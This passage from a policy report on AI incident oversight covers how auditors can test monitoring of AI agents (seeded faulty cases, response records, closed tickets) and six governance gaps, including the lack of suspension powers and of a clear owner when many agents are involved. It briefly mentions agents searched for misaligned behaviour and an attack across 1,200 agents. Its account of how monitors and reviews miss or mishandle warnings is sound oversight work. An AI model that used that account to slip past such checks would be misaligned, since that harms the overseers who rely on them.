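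In hindsight, somebody should have investigated the first ticket, but it may have been one of hundreds that day. A more realistic rule would be for staff to compare rejection rates as soon as they receive two tickets about the same problem with the same software version. The second ticket arrived on day 10, so if staff had held the doubtful rejections from day 11, about 4,200 of the 5,300 wrongful rejections would not have gone out.

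The Medicare dates show why the auditor should separate the steps. About 88 days passed between the breach and the closing of the portal, 83 of them before OpenAI sent its email. If Services Australia's staff had worked twice as fast, they would have saved less than three days.

**Recorded decisions.** A proper record names the person who decided, the evidence they had and their reason, even if they decided to do nothing. A ticket that support staff closed with "advised customer to upload the CV again" doesn't count. The auditor should also read a sample of the decisions to do nothing. OpenAI's choice on 27 June could have scored perfectly on this measure, because responders investigated the alert and somebody made a decision.

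**Confirmed fixes.** The provider repaired the extraction tool, held doubtful rejections until the repair was ready, asked all 400 employers to reopen affected applications, and asked the tool's maker to warn its other customers. The evaluator confirmed that the repair and the hold had worked. Only 310 employers replied that they had reopened the applications. If the wrongful rejections were spread evenly across employers, about 1,190 people would still be waiting for a second reading. Nobody had asked the tool's maker whether it had warned its other customers.

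**Seeded events.** Seeding a reviewer's queue with known mistakes measures whether the reviewer recognises them. Here the auditor also checks whether each case reaches someone who can restrict the agent. The auditor could run a copy of the faulty version with an invented employer's account, so that no real recruiter wastes time on fake applicants. Suppose the monitor flagged 18 of 20 cases, reviewers recognised 15 of those, and 12 warnings reached somebody with the power to hold rejections. The true share of cases that reach such a person could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so 20 cases are too few to compare this provider with another. But three warnings didn't reach anyone with that power even though a reviewer had correctly recognised the problem, and more training for reviewers wouldn't fix that.

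Public authorities could test themselves in the same way, and more cheaply. A test message to Services Australia's public inbox would have shown how long a warning could wait there.

If outsiders such as applicants, employers or journalists were the first to find five of a provider's eight incidents, the provider's own monitoring is probably poor. A low share of incidents found by outsiders is harder to interpret, because they may have had no way of noticing them. The result also depends on whose monitoring the auditor is testing. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself, though late, while Services Australia learned of it from an outsider.

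A company that knows how its oversight is measured can improve its results without improving the oversight. Staff can close tickets within an hour, fill in decisions from a template, or stop counting minor incidents. The auditor should therefore choose the sample, work from the original records, and report the slowest cases as well as the typical one. In the Hugging Face case, the median response time would be of little use if it left out the alert on 27 June.

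### Six governance gaps

Some of the failures in these cases came from bad decisions, and a company can correct those itself. Others would recur even with careful staff, because nobody had the access, capacity or authority to prevent them.

Capacity is the hardest gap to close with a new law. According to Information Age, OpenAI said the week before the Australian hearing that it was using about 7,000 processors to search 50 petabytes of data for misaligned behaviour, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, a year of searching would cost over $180 million. No AI regulator is likely to repeat such a search, so public authorities will have to rely on companies to search most of the data and use public budgets to check samples.

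A trigger for reporting slow and dispersed harm has to add cases together. For example, the law could require a report once pooled data indicate that a single fault has harmed 500 people, however little it harmed each one. The diploma fault would reach that number on day 5. But companies would have to make many comparisons, and each could produce a false alarm. If the provider checked 50 groups of applicants every month and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, it would have two or three false alarms a month. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would reduce this to about one every 20 months, and a fault that doubles rejections would still show up clearly in data from 400 employers.

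Suspending an agent by mistake also does harm. If an authority wrongly stopped the agent's rejections at all 400 employers for five days, recruiters would have to spend about 8,300 hours reading applications. Keeping emergency orders short and allowing quick appeals would limit the harm. It would also make officials more willing to use the power, since a mistake wouldn't last long.

Divided ownership can also make an attack harder to detect and stop. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority, such as the internet. OpenAI governed all the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so it could shut them down once it knew about the attack. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 50 companies, each company could have stopped only its own agents and might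 have seen only a small part of the attack.

Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, but have the law also recognise what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. That is a fair way for a court to divide the blame afterwards, but during an incident it could leave 50 companies arguing about their shares of the blame. The companies also need to agree on one coordinator beforehand.

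Countries have the same problem. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Each organisation can investigate its own systems, but OpenAI holds the full list and most of the evidence.

The staffing figures and the legal remedies in this table are rough suggestions.

| Gap | Evidence | Possible remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right to the data | METR needed OpenAI's invitation and got a fuller set of transcripts only on its third visit | A legal duty to preserve records after a serious incident and open them to an independent investigator | For a narrow review, three researchers for six days on site and about $400,000 in computing; weeks or months for a full one, with some risk to privacy and trade secrets |
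| No recipient with capacity | OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours in a public inbox, and the AI Safety Institute heard nine days after it arrived | One national contact point that answers at any hour and forwards warnings to every relevant body | About five full-time staff to keep one person on duty around the clock, plus specialists on call |
| No threshold for slow or dispersed harm | The sepsis model in Michigan missed 1,709 cases that individual reports would probably not have revealed | A duty to report once pooled data suggest that one fault has harmed a set number of people | Regular comparisons by every provider, and some false alarms |
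| No power to act | METR could only describe what it found, and Australia's accepted recommendations created no new duty | Emergency suspension orders with a short time limit and a quick appeal | Up to 8,300 hours of recruiters' time for one mistaken five-day order |
| No duty to confirm the fix | OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were online again within about a day; most of Waymo's known school-bus violations came after its update | An independent test before restoration and another check a month later | About 25 hours for each test of 299 CVs, and several more days of restricted service |
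| No owner when several agents or countries are involved | OpenAI notified over 100 organisations, and Australia's early account of the other government sites proved too reassuring | A lead investigator named in advance, and a duty on the company to give every affected country the same list of incidents | Slow negotiations between governments, and less control for each over what becomes public |
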